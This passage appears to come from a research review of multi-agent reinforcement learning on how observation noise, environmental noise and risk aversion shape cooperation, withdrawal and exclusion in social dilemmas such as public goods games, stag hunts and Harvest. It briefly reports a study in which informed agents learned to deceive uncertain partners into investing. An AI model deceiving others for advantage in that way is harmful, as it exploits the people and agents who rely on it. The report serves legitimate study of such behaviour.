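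Orzan and colleagues used a pool of ten agents. In each of 10,000 training epochs, two of them played 200 rounds with f drawn from between 0.5 and 3.5. The agents learned with deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each action from what the agent observes. In the noisy condition, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 distorted the f that each agent saw. Orzan and colleagues call this environmental uncertainty, but in this report's terms it is observation noise, because the payoffs themselves don't change.

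The table shows how often agents invested, averaged over 20 runs. The "best use" column, calculated for this reference, shows how often an agent would invest if it made the best use of its noisy readings.

| f | Exact readings | Noisy readings | Best use of noisy readings | Noisy, with reputation | Noisy, with intrinsic reward | Noisy, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
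| 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 3.5 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Noise cut investment from 0.98 to 0.40 at f = 3.5, where a perfectly selfish agent would invest, so greater selfishness can't explain the fall. The fall at f = 1.5 is harder to interpret because the starting figure of 0.78 is oddly high. Keeping the coins earns more at that value, and agents that used a simpler learning method (tabular Q-learning) converged to keeping them.

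Some of the fall is unavoidable. Because the values of f are spread evenly around 2, an agent does best to invest whenever its reading is above 2. When f is 3.5, noise pushes the reading below 2 about 23% of the time, so even an ideal agent would invest in only 77% of rounds. The trained agents invested about half as often, as if they needed a reading of around 4. They were more reluctant than the noise justified, and it isn't clear why.

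Orzan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first gave each agent a public reputation, good or bad. An agent earned a good reputation by investing with a partner whose reputation was good or withholding its coins from one whose reputation was bad. The second added an intrinsic reward equal to what the agent would have earned against a copy of itself if its reading of f had been correct. This intrinsic reward made up 90% of the agent's total reward.

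Both remedies restored much of the lost investment at f = 3.5, and together they raised it to 0.83. They also increased investment at f = 0.5, where investing destroys coins. Adding "steering agents", which follow the reputation rule without learning, had the same drawback. With steering agents as 90% of the pool and no intrinsic reward, investment reached 1.00 at f = 3.5 but also 0.45 at f = 0.5. With the intrinsic reward alone, agents used their readings almost as well as possible. This may be because two biases offset each other, since playing against a copy of itself rewards an agent for investing whenever its reading is above 1.

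### Shared noise that makes cooperation stable

Barfuss and Mann found that observation noise can also have the opposite effect. In their model, two agents face either a prisoner's dilemma, where each agent does better by defecting, whatever its partner does, or a stag hunt, where each agent does best by matching its partner and both prefer mutual cooperation. The two games are equally likely. Each agent observes which game it is in, but misreads it with a probability that they varied from 0 to 0.5. They calculated the average course of learning directly instead of simulating individual trials, starting from 100 random pairs of policies at each noise level.

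Without noise, the agents defected in the prisoner's dilemma and usually cooperated in the stag hunt. A little noise made the agents worse off, because they sometimes mistook a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma and defected. But above a critical noise level, cooperating regardless of what they observed became a stable strategy, and agents that learned it earned more than agents with perfect information. Agents that started from less favourable policies could still end up defecting against each other.

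The following payoffs, chosen for illustration, show where a critical level comes from.

| What happens | Agent's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | Agent's payoff in the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 5 | 5 |
| Only the partner cooperates | 7 | 1 |
| Only the agent cooperates | −2 | −2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |

With perfect information, the agents earn 0 in one game and 5 in the other, or 2.5 on average. If each agent misreads the game one time in ten and keeps the same policy, the average falls to 2.23.

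Now suppose that the partner always cooperates and the agent sees a prisoner's dilemma. If the probability of a misreading is ν, defecting gains the agent 2 units with probability 1 − ν and loses it 4 units with probability ν. The expected gain is 2 − 6ν, which is negative when ν exceeds one third. Above that level, if both agents always cooperate, each earns 5 and neither benefits from defecting.

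This also suggests why the two experiments differ. As readings become less informative, an agent increasingly plays as if it were in the average of the games it might face. In the illustration, the average game rewards cooperating with a cooperator. In the public goods experiment, the average value of f is 2, at which investing and keeping earn the same payoff. If Orzan and colleagues had drawn f between 1.5 and 4.5, an agent with useless readings would have done best to invest every time. Noise about payoffs therefore does not inherently make agents hostile or friendly, and the mixture of games in training can determine which effect it has.

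### Noise on one side only

The benefit of noise disappears when only one agent's observations are noisy. In Barfuss and Mann's model, slight noise lowered only the ill-informed agent's reward. At high noise levels, that agent learned to cooperate regardless of what it observed, while the well-informed agent cooperated in the stag hunt and defected in the prisoner's dilemma. With the illustrative payoffs, the well-informed agent then earns 6 on average and the ill-informed agent 1.5, compared with 5 each when both have very noisy information.

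Communication can increase this advantage. In *Emergent Cooperation and Deception in Public Good Games* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2023), agents could send messages before deciding whether to invest. Sending a message didn't reduce the sender's payoff or commit it to anything, and the agents learned for themselves how to use the messages. When all the agents were equally uncertain about f, messages increased cooperation, even above the level that agents with exact readings reached without messages. When only some were uncertain, the informed agents learned to deceive the uncertain ones into investing. *Learning in public goods games* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2025) reports the same contrast between equal and unequal uncertainty. According to slides on this work from CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, an uncertain agent resisted deception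 better if it modelled its own uncertainty, but it still couldn't recover enough information.

In both experiments, the agent with noisy information did worse. An agent that learns under noise its neighbours don't share may therefore become easier to exploit rather than more controlling. An informed agent benefits from a partner that is free to act but badly informed. Restraining the partner would end that benefit, so the informed agent has a reason to mislead it instead. Experimenters who add noise to a world with several agents should therefore record which agents it affects.

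### Noise in the agents' moves and in their surroundings

So far the noise has affected only what agents perceive. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, Mahadew and Shock (2026) added noise to the moves themselves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. With probability ε, an agent that meant to cooperate defected instead, or the reverse. This is environmental noise, like the wind that sends an agent through the wrong door. An agent that sees its partner defect can't tell whether the partner meant to.

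Mahadew and Shock's agents used active inference, a method in which an agent keeps a probabilistic model of its surroundings and chooses actions that should bring outcomes it prefers or reduce its uncertainty. One type of agent knew the true value of ε and estimated the partner's hidden intention from the partner's moves. The other type took every move at face value. Each pair learned while playing 5,000 rounds, and Mahadew and Shock repeated this with 30 random seeds.

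Without noise, pairs that estimated intentions and pairs that took moves at face value both cooperated almost perfectly. When each move had a 5% chance of being flipped (ε = 0.05), the pairs that estimated intentions cooperated more. But their cooperation fell sharply between ε = 0.10 and ε = 0.15, and at ε = 0.15 both agents cooperated in only 25% of rounds. Flipped moves alone can't explain a rate that low, because two agents that always meant to cooperate would still both cooperate in 72% of rounds at that noise level.

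When the agents considered five rounds at a time, they could still tell a well-meaning partner with flipped moves from a hostile one almost every time, so confusion about intentions wasn't the cause either. But as noise increased, they became less confident that the partner would remain well-meaning. After 500 rounds of learning, they put the probability that a cooperating partner would intend to cooperate again at 0.95 with ε = 0.05, 0.91 with ε = 0.10 and 0.76 with ε = 0.15. Over five rounds, those probabilities compound to 0.79, 0.61 and 0.26. At the highest noise level, each agent therefore expected hostility within its planning horizon and retaliated, which gave the other agent good reason to expect hostility too.

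The collapse came from two learners adapting to each other. It did not occur against Tit-for-Tat, a fixed strategy that copies its partner's last move. In the stag hunt, where a player has no temptation to defect against a cooperator, the two types of agent performed similarly. Randomness in players' moves doesn't always do harm. Godara and Herminghaus (2023), in *Bounded learning and planning in public goods games*, found that noise in players' contributions can increase cooperation among simulated agents with limited memory and planning.

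Mahadew and Shock found that environmental noise made a neighbour less predictable. In the earlier calculation for surprise minimisation, noise strengthened the motive to freeze a neighbour only when it had this effect. The fall from 0.95 to 0.76 raises the uncertainty about a cooperating partner's next intention from 0.27 bits to 0.79, so an agent that minimised surprise would gain more by fixing its partner's behaviour in the noisier game. Mahadew and Shock's agents had no way to do this and could only defect.

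In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) varied how random the agents' surroundings were. Two agents moved on a five-by-five grid with two plants and a stag. Each agent earned 25 points if they reached the stag together, lost 1 if it reached the stag alone, and earned 2 for reaching a plant. The researchers made eight versions of the game by varying whether the agents started in fixed or random places, whether the stag started in a fixed or random place, and whether the stag moved at random or towards the nearest agent. They trained pairs of agents five times in each version.

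In three of the four versions with a randomly moving stag, the agents almost always ended up foraging for plants. In the other five versions, they mostly learned to hunt together. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, and Yasir and colleagues call foraging the risk-dominant one because it avoids the danger of hunting alone. By the usual criterion, though, hunting is risk-dominant here because it does better when the partner is equally likely to hunt or forage. With these rewards, hunting would then earn 12 points on average, compared with 2 for foraging.

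Agents that learned to forage earned average rewards of just under 2 each, and twelve times as much training didn't help them. When Yasir and colleagues first trained agents without any reward for plants and then restored that reward, the agents kept hunting and earned about 8 to 15 each, depending on the version. The foragers had probably met at the stag too rarely early in training to learn how much reward they could get by hunting together.

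Randomness itself was probably not responsible. A stag that walks towards the agents is easier to catch as well as more predictable, so the versions with a randomly moving stag also offered less reward for hunting. A stag that followed a fixed route regardless of where the agents were would be a fairer comparison. Also, when the agents started in fixed corners and the stag moved at random, giving the stag a random starting place led the agents back to hunting, so in that case more randomness increased cooperation.

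The agents that settled for plants had withdrawn from each other. They could share squares, so neither could block the other's way.

### Why less cooperation is not more restriction

Defection makes a partner poorer without taking away its choices. In the public goods game with f = 1.5, a player gets 3 fewer coins if its partner doesn't invest, whichever move the player makes. The player still has two moves that lead to different outcomes, so its empowerment is 1 bit whatever the partner does.

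These experiments provide indirect evidence about what an agent would lose by restricting its partner. A partner that invests at f = 3.5 gives the other player 7 coins. An unrestricted partner is therefore worth about 6.9 coins per round if it invests 98% of the time, as partners did with exact readings, but only 2.8 if it invests 40% of the time. An agent that could exclude its partner from the game would lose less by doing so in the noisy condition. In Barfuss and Mann's model, by contrast, high shared noise can make partners cooperate more, so an agent would lose more by excluding one.

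Noise can therefore weaken or strengthen a deterrent against restricting others, but changing the deterrent does not give an agent a motive to restrict them. In the public goods game with f = 3.5, an agent gains nothing by excluding even the least cooperative partner, because a partner that keeps its coins does not harm the agent. For noise to lead to restriction, the agent would also need to gain something by restricting others, such as a larger share of a scarce resource or relief from interference.

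### Agents trained under uncertainty and tested without it

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, trained agents under uncertainty and then tested them without noise, which can reveal a lasting inclination. At the start of each training episode, the program divided the agents into random groups whose members shared rewards in random proportions. Each agent received a noisy reading of who shared with whom, along with a measure of how noisy the reading was. In the test, every agent played the original selfish game, with no shared rewards, and had exact information that no rewards were shared.

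The idea was that an agent unsure whether its partner is a friend has to watch what the partner does. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma lasting ten rounds on average, agents trained only for their own reward learned to defect every time. Agents trained under uncertainty cooperated with each other in the selfish test but defected against a program that always defected. They learned this reciprocity sooner when the limit on the noise was higher. Without noise, reciprocity was less stable, and it never appeared if group members also shared their rewards almost equally.

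Agents learned to cooperate only when the noise gave them different information. When both received the same noisy readings, they learned to defect every time. When they had equal noise levels but separate readings, they learned to cooperate, though they often kept cooperating with a partner that always defected. They reciprocated most strongly when both the noise levels and the readings differed. Barfuss and Mann's agents had equal noise levels and separate readings, so their result agrees with the second case. A plausible reason for the pattern is that agents with identical information can't learn anything about their relationship by watching each other.

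Uncertainty also helped agents judge others by reputation. In a three-player version, Baker kept a trained agent out of the game until the last round, when it faced a player it had watched but never played against. Agents trained under uncertainty tended to cooperate with a player that had always cooperated and defect against one that had always defected. Agents trained without uncertainty never learned to do this. But in two grid-world games about shared resources, uncertainty made no difference, and randomly sharing rewards was enough to produce cooperation.

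These results show that uncertainty in training can change how agents treat each other in a later test without that uncertainty. In the repeated dilemma, the agents shifted towards conditional cooperation, and their only way to act against a partner was to defect.

Baker's *Oasis* game did let agents restrict each other. Three agents must eat to survive, but there is only enough food for two. An agent has at most 20 units of health and loses one at each step. It can spend a step eating, doing nothing or attacking a nearby agent, which takes 5 units from the victim. An agent that dies loses 100 points and is stuck at the edge of the arena for 100 steps. Killing a rival therefore removes its options for a while, but the attacker gives up steps it could have spent eating.

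Agents trained only for their own reward died often, and the deaths were spread fairly evenly among the three. Agents trained with shared rewards died less often. When that training also included uncertainty, two agents tended to team up and keep the third away from the food, and in some cases one agent accounted for up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. This exclusion was stronger than among agents trained with shared rewards but no uncertainty. It also appeared in the selfish test, where the two partners no longer shared rewards.

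Of the experiments in this group, *Oasis* comes closest to showing that uncertainty in training makes agents restrict others more, but its measurements could be interpreted in other ways. Agents can die from hunger or attacks, and Baker doesn't report these deaths separately. The worst-off agent's 90% share is also of a smaller total number of deaths. If total deaths fell by more than about 63%, that agent would die less often than it did when deaths were evenly spread.

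The uncertainty in *Oasis* concerned whose rewards an agent shared, while the conflict over food came from scarcity. Uncertainty may have made agents better at forming partnerships, and the third agent may have lost out because there wasn't enough food for everyone. Testing the same trained agents with enough food for three would show whether they still excluded one. Counting attacks separately from starvation would show how much of the exclusion was deliberate.

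## Risk-averse learners: withdrawal, defection or better teamwork

A risk-averse agent with an unpredictable neighbour could restrain the neighbour, move away from it or arrange not to depend on it. Several research teams have built risk aversion into learning agents and trained them alongside other agents. Some of these risk-averse agents stopped contributing to their group, some stayed out of the group, and some worked harder for it, depending on what they were averse to and which action was safe.

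### A discount on the group's reward

Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities*, split each player's reward in the public goods game into two parts. An agent's utility is

u = C^β + K,

where C is the total it expects to receive from the shared pot and K is the total it expects to keep for itself. If β is 1, the agent simply adds up its coins. If β is below 1, each further coin from the pot adds less utility than the one before. Orzan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion, because what an agent gets from the pot depends on the multiplication factor f and on the other players. A value of β above 1 makes the agent risk-seeking.

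They trained a pool of 20 agents, which played in groups of four for ten rounds at a time. Each agent had four coins, and f was between 0.5 and 6.5. In a group of four, an agent gains from its own investment only when f is above 4. In the noisy condition, each agent's reading of f had a random error with a standard deviation of 2.

When every agent was risk-averse (β = 0.5), the group moved strongly towards defection at all four values of f tested (0.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 6.5), whether readings were exact or noisy. Agents with a β of 2 or more cooperated much more than risk-neutral ones. In a mixed population with values of β spread around 1, cooperation broke down even at f = 6.5, where investing is in each agent's own interest. The risk-averse agents already defected without noise, so adding it could hardly have lowered their cooperation further. This makes the experiment a poor test of whether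 noise and risk aversion reinforce each other.

It is also doubtful that risk made these agents defect. Suppose f is known to be 6.5 and the other three players are certain to invest. In a single round, an agent gets 26 coins from the pot if it invests. If it keeps its 4 coins, it gets 19.5 from the pot, for a total of 23.5. With β = 0.5, investing has a utility of √26, or 5.10, and keeping has a utility of √19.5 + 4, or 8.42. The agent therefore gives up 2.5 coins by keeping its own, although there is no uncertainty to avoid. The exponent makes coins from the pot worth less than coins the agent keeps, whether or not they are at risk. The learning algorithm's approximation of this utility may also penalise some variation in returns, but coins from the pot are discounted even without that variation.

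Taking the square root of the agent's total coins would be a more standard model of risk aversion. Such an agent would invest whenever it knew that f was above 4, because investing then brings it more coins whatever the others do. It might still defect if f was uncertain. Suppose nobody else invests, and f is 6.5 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 otherwise. Investing four coins returns 4.1 on average, but the average square root of the return is 1.81, compared with 2 for keeping the coins. Observation noise could therefore make a truly risk-averse agent defect more.

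### Loss aversion and keeping out

In *Risk-Sensitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Network Aggregative Markov Games*, Ghaemi, Kebriaei and colleagues (2024) instead used cumulative prospect theory, which economists and psychologists developed to describe how people choose under risk. The theory treats outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, gives extra weight to small probabilities, and multiplies the weight of losses by a factor λ. An agent with a λ of 2.6 gives a one-unit loss 2.6 times the weight of a one-unit gain.

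Four agents were all connected to each other in a network. At each step, each agent chose how far to get involved with the others, on a scale from 0 to 2. Its reward was

own reward + (others' average involvement) × (community coefficient) × (own involvement).

The agent's own reward averaged 0.5. The researchers drew the community coefficient at random between −2.5 and 2.5, so involvement could bring a large gain or a large loss. An agent that chose 0 settled for a small profit that didn't depend on the others' choices at that step.

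Suppose an agent has an own reward of 0.5, and getting involved is equally likely to add 1 or subtract 1. It then ends up with 1.5 or −0.5, which is still 0.5 on average. If losses count 2.6 times as much as gains, the average falls to 0.1, and staying out is better. (This ignores the other features of prospect theory.)

Ghaemi and colleagues compared agents that were all risk-neutral, agents that all had a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 2.6, and two mixed groups, averaging the results over eight runs. The more loss-averse the agents were, the more often they chose 0, which the researchers interpret as social isolation. The comparison with risk-neutral agents doesn't isolate loss aversion, because prospect theory also bends the utility function and distorts probabilities. Its effect is easier to isolate in one of the mixed groups, where one agent had a λ of 3.2 and the others 2.6.

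The experiment did not vary the amount of noise, and it gave the agents no action aimed at restricting a neighbour. Withdrawal can still take away some of other agents' options. If three agents all choose 0, their average involvement is 0, and the fourth agent gets the same immediate reward from each of its three actions. One agent can't do this to a neighbour alone, but when everyone withdraws for their own safety, each loses the chance to gain from the others.

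### Caution about a partner

Ghaemi and colleagues' agents were averse to losses from any source. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, studied agents that are cautious specifically about social unpredictability. A strategically risk-averse agent judges each of its options by how well it would do if its partner behaved somewhat worse than usual:

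value = minimum over p of [expected utility against p + KL(p ‖ q)/τ]

Here q is the partner's actual policy and p is an alternative one. The KL term treats small departures from q as more plausible than large ones. The parameter τ sets how cautious the agent is. As τ approaches 0, the agent plans for the partner's actual policy, and when τ is very high, it plans for the worst the partner could do.

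In one of Qu and colleagues' examples, two agents each earn 1 unit if at least one of them does a task, and any agent that does it loses 0.4. Suppose the partner works nine times in ten. An agent that relies on it earns 0.9 on average, while an agent that does the work itself earns a certain 0.6. A risk-neutral agent therefore leaves the work to its partner. With risk aversion of τ = 5, an agent values relying on the partner at only 0.45, so it does the work itself. The agent switches at a τ of about 3.4.

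Qu and colleagues prove that this effect holds throughout a class of collaborative games in which agents share a reward that is a quadratic function of their total effort, and each incurs a quadratic penalty for its own effort. The expected shared reward strictly increases as the agents become more risk-averse, because an agent that allows for its partner falling short has a reason to make up the difference. The increase continues until τ is so large that the model breaks down.

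In a simple case, two robots push an object towards a target. Each pays for the force it uses, so each would like the other to do more. Risk-neutral robots provide a third of the required force each, and the object stops short. In the model, a robot's average share of the required force is

1/(3 − τε/2),

where ε sets how random the robots' own pushes are. If τε = 1, each robot provides 0.4 of the force, which is the best division for the pair once the cost of effort is included. As τε approaches 2, each provides nearly half. The object then gets closer to the target, but the extra effort costs the robots more than the improvement is worth.

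With τ fixed at 1, the formula predicts that raising ε from 0 to 1 increases each robot's share from 0.33 to 0.40. A cautious robot therefore works harder when its partner is more erratic, because extra effort protects it and it has no means of controlling the other robot.

A second theorem concerns free-riding, which Qu and colleagues define as the difference between two partners' costs. If the agents' caution, τ, is greater than C/δ², where C is a constant that depends on the game and on how randomly the agents act, this difference cannot exceed δ in any equilibrium. Halving this limit therefore requires four times as much caution. Caution limits free-riding because a free-rider has the most to lose if its partner stops working.

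### Tests with unfamiliar partners

Qu and colleagues trained cautious agents by giving each one an adversary that takes the partner's place. The adversary learns to lower the agent's reward but is penalized for departing from the real partner's policy. They compared this method with ordinary PPO, then paired the trained agents with unfamiliar partners.

In a small kitchen game based on Overcooked, both agents earned 1 point when either picked up an onion and 10 when either put one in a pot. Each lost 0.2 points for moving and 2 for a collision. Ordinary training always produced pairs in which one agent avoided moving and relied on the other's work. When two of these idle agents were paired, they got little done. The risk-averse agents both worked, scored higher with their training partners and did about as well with new partners. Free-riding disappeared when the researchers raised τ above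 a threshold.

In Tag, two chasers earn a shared reward for catching a runner. Risk-averse chasers did slightly worse than ordinary ones with their training partners, but much better with new partners or a new runner. In a four-player version of the card game Hanabi, risk-averse agents also had steadier results with new partners than ordinary agents did.

In the last experiment, two small language models worked on school mathematics problems for three rounds and saw each other's answers after each round. A problem counted as solved only if both models ended with the right answer. The table shows the share of problems solved when models trained by the same method were paired for the first time.

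| Models in the pair | Ordinary training | Risk-averse training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 0.6B | 60.5% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen2.5 3B | 65.1% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B | 84.6% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen2.5 3B | 57.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 4B | 71.1% | 84.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen3 4B | 70.9% | 73.2% |

The researchers also paired each trained model with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model not trained for the task, and counted only the trained model's answers. Caution raised the accuracy of Qwen3 0.6B from 58.7% to 67.1% and of Qwen2.5 3B from 55.2% to 63.2%. The other two models gained 2.7 and 1.6 points. Qu and colleagues call this experiment preliminary, and the smallest gains could be due to chance, but the cautious models did better in all ten comparisons.

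### Which action is safe

Cautious agents worked more in Qu and colleagues' games because working protected them from a partner's failure. In other games, cooperating exposes an agent to that failure. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) analyses a stag hunt in which an agent earns 5 if both agents hunt the stag, loses 5 if it hunts the stag alone and earns 2 for hunting a hare, whatever its partner does. A risk-neutral agent hunts the stag if its partner is at least 70% likely to join in. If the agent subtracts half the standard deviation of its payoff from its expected payoff, the partner must be about 87% likely to join in. Ganguly and colleagues prove that this kind of penalty always raises the trust an agent needs before it cooperates.

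In a grid game in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026), risk-averse training instead leads both agents to cooperate. An agent in its defection zone earns 3 if the other cooperates and nothing otherwise, while an agent in the cooperation zone always earns at least 0.5. Each agent learns to cooperate because it prepares for an adversarial partner, and defecting against such a partner earns nothing.

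*Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity* (Merhej, Melo and colleagues, 2022) studies another game in which contributing is the protective action. Six agents each decide whether to give up a tenth of their wealth. If fewer than three do, each agent has a probability r of losing 70% of what it has left. Each agent's reward is the logarithm of the fraction of its wealth that remains, so all of them are risk-averse. Agents contributed more as r rose. When r differed between agents, those at high risk didn't contribute enough extra to make up for the lower contributions of those at low risk, and large differences made groups fail more often.

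This result doesn't separate unpredictability from threat. A disaster with a probability of 0.9 is more predictable than one with a probability of 0.5, but the expected loss is larger, which may be why the agents contributed more.

### Paying to restrict a partner

The agents in these games could contribute, defect, withdraw or work harder, but they had no separate action that let them give up reward to restrict a partner. In Tag, chasers pursue a runner, but they earned reward for catching it under both training methods. These experiments are therefore weak evidence about what risk-averse agents would do if they could give up reward to restrict others.

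Adding a freeze action to these games would not make them much better tests. In the stag hunt, an agent can already get a guaranteed reward of 2 by hunting a hare, so it gains nothing by taking a penalty to freeze its partner. In the network game, an agent that chooses 0 itself gets the same immediate reward as it would by freezing everyone else at 0, and it avoids the penalty for freezing. In the task that one worker can complete, a frozen partner does no work.

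Suppose an agent in that task can give up some reward to lock its partner into working. A risk-neutral agent earns 0.9 by relying on the partner, so it would give up at most 0.1 for the lock. A risk-averse agent with τ = 5 would otherwise do the work itself for 0.6, so it would give up as much as 0.4. If it could not do the work itself, it would give up as much as 0.55. Risk aversion can therefore lead an agent both to contribute more and to give up more reward to control its partner.

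*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) concerns punishment, another way for agents to influence each other. Punishment restricts an agent if it immobilises the agent or removes it from the game, but a fine leaves the agent with the same moves and only makes some of them less rewarding.

A test of whether risk aversion leads to restriction would need a neighbour that can harm the agent even if the agent does not cooperate with it. The agent would also need a choice between restraining the neighbour and leaving, each of which reduces its payoff by a known amount. In the earlier calculation, the agent with logarithmic utility would give up as much as 0.83 to escape the neighbour's gamble in calm weather and 1.28 in noisy weather. If restraining the neighbour reduces its payoff by 1 and leaving reduces it by 1.5, that agent should tolerate the neighbour in calm weather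 and restrain it in noisy weather. If the two reductions are swapped, it should leave in noisy weather instead. An agent with exponential utility should make the same choice in both kinds of weather.

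## Tagging and exclusion in shared-resource games

Most of the agents described so far could defect or withdraw, but could not exclude another agent. In many games about shared food, agents can fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival. Researchers have used these games since 2017 to study when agents learn to exclude each other, but they have mostly varied the amount of food and seldom its predictability.

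### Gathering

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi et al., 2017) studies pairs of agents trained in a grid game called Gathering. Each apple is worth 1 point and grows back a fixed number of frames after an agent takes it. An agent can fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set time. Firing earns no points and uses up a move, so an agent's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself.

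Leibo and colleagues varied how long the apples took to grow back and how long a removed agent stayed out. After 40 million training steps, they measured how often the two agents fired while both were in the game. Agents fired more when apples were scarcer or removal lasted longer. Agents that gave more weight to later rewards also fired more, probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes later. So did agents with larger neural networks, since hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples.

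The experiment did not vary environmental noise, and the apples always grew back on schedule. It did include social unpredictability, since each agent's rival was still learning and made some moves at random. But when apples grew back faster than a single agent could collect them, even far-sighted agents did not learn to fire, so the rival's unpredictability alone gave these agents no reason to remove it.

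### A territory in the commons

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) put twelve agents in a larger game, often called Harvest. Apples grow back faster when more remain nearby, and if the agents strip a patch bare, it stays bare until the episode ends. One hit from the beam removes an agent for 25 steps.

When all twelve agents could fire, their behaviour went through three phases. Over roughly the first 900 episodes, they learned to find apples and stopped firing, because it brought them no benefit. They then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random. From about episode 1,500, they began to remove each other when apples were scarce, and gradually started doing so when apples were more plentiful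 too. With fewer agents harvesting at any moment, the apples recovered, and the total harvest rose slightly above its original level.

In another run, only one of the twelve agents could fire a beam. It learned to control part of the map and drive the others out with the beam. The other eleven depleted the apples in the rest of the map, while the armed agent kept a healthy stock in its territory. It moved over a smaller area than they did and collected more apples.

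This is clear evidence that an ordinary reinforcement learner can learn to constrain others without being rewarded for it. The armed agent had a strong motive unrelated to noise, since any apple a rival took from its territory also slowed the growth of the remaining ones. This may also be why agents kept firing when apples were plentiful.

Exclusion sometimes benefited the group. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended. *Gossip Agents* (2026) likewise attributes sustainable harvesting in this game to the exclusion of competitors, not to voluntary restraint. But the agents fired more than was good for the group. Late in training, each agent did better by firing, regardless of what the others did, although the average harvest would have been highest if seven of the twelve had not fired.

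### Recent work on aggression in Harvest

In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) measured aggression in Harvest by how often each agent fired. They placed agents in social networks and varied whose rewards each agent cared about, but left the apples' growth rate at its default.

In one network of five agents, each agent was trained to value the rewards of every agent it had a direct tie to. By the end of training, the two agents with the most ties scored about 20 each on the measure of firing, compared with 5 to 18 for the others. Gao and Ventresca interpret this as cooperation, because the agents with the most ties tended to give up apples and fire at agents that were depleting the group's supply. In a star-shaped network, the central agent learned to do this in only two of five runs. In the other three, the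 outer agents fired at each other indiscriminately.

The number of shots therefore doesn't show what an agent is trying to achieve. In this version, the shooter gives up 1 point each time it fires, and the target loses 50 points if hit. The beam thus penalizes the target but doesn't restrict it.

Other recent studies also vary something besides randomness. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) gives half the agents a wider beam in one version of Harvest and changes the size of the agents' rewards in another. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) tests a method for sustaining cooperation when rewards change. In a two-agent version, each agent earned about 0.3 points per step if both left some apples and neither stunned the other, but about 0.06 if both stripped the apples and stunned each other. Because stripping and stunning occurred together, these figures don't show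 how much of the loss came from exclusion.

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to varying unpredictability. Its version of Harvest has randomly generated layouts and about 60 million possible sets of hidden rules for rewards and regrowth. Each layout and set of rules stays the same for five trials, so agents can learn them. However, Guo and colleagues tested language models that had already finished training, and their main results concern how long the apples lasted and how evenly the agents shared them. None of these experiments compares steady and erratic regrowth at the same average supply.

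### How noise and scarcity become confused

Apples regrow at random in Perolat and colleagues' game, but the average speed of regrowth and its variability change together. The regrowth probabilities below come from their paper, and the waiting times are calculated from those probabilities, assuming the number of nearby apples stays the same.

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait (steps) | Standard deviation of wait (steps) |
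|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never regrows | – |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 | 99.5 |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 | 19.5 |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 | 9.5 |

An experimenter who lowered the chance of regrowth to make apples scarcer would also make their return harder to predict. If agents then fired more, either change could be responsible. A better experiment would compare apples that return after exactly 20 steps with apples that have a 5% chance of returning at each step. The average wait is the same, but only the second kind is unpredictable.

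Even then, noise in regrowth can create scarcity. Suppose an agent takes one apple every 20 steps from a close group of four. The missing apple is always back in time if regrowth takes a fixed 20 steps, but if it instead has a 5% chance of regrowing at each step, it is still missing 36% of the time. If the agent then takes another apple, only two remain, and each missing apple's chance of returning falls to 1% per step. A run of bad luck can therefore destroy a patch that would have lasted under steady regrowth.

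Scarcity can also create unpredictability. Suppose a rival eats from a tree once every 100 steps, at times the agent doesn't know. If the apple grows back in 5 steps, it is missing 5% of the time, and the agent's uncertainty about finding it is 0.29 bits. If it takes 50 steps, it is missing half the time, and the uncertainty is 1 bit. The regrowth time is fixed in both cases. Slower regrowth makes food scarcer and makes the rival a larger source of uncertainty, so the firing in Gathering could look like a response to unpredictability even if the agents fired only to get more apples.

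An existing game could help separate these effects. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a suite of more than 50 multi-agent environments. One of them, Territory: Inside Out, generates a new maze of claimable resources for each episode. Experimenters could train some agents in a single fixed maze and others in changing mazes with the same number of resources. They would also have to record how often agents exclude each other, because the suite scores agents mainly by their average reward.

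### Why unpredictability might reduce exclusion

A theory from ecology predicts less exclusion in an unpredictable world. Brown (1964), in *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems*, argued that animals evolve to defend a resource when they compete for it and when it is economically defendable, meaning that the benefits of defending it outweigh the time, energy and risk involved. Food that moves around or soon disappears is generally not worth defending. Brandt's cormorants, for example, defend their nests but not the sea where they feed.

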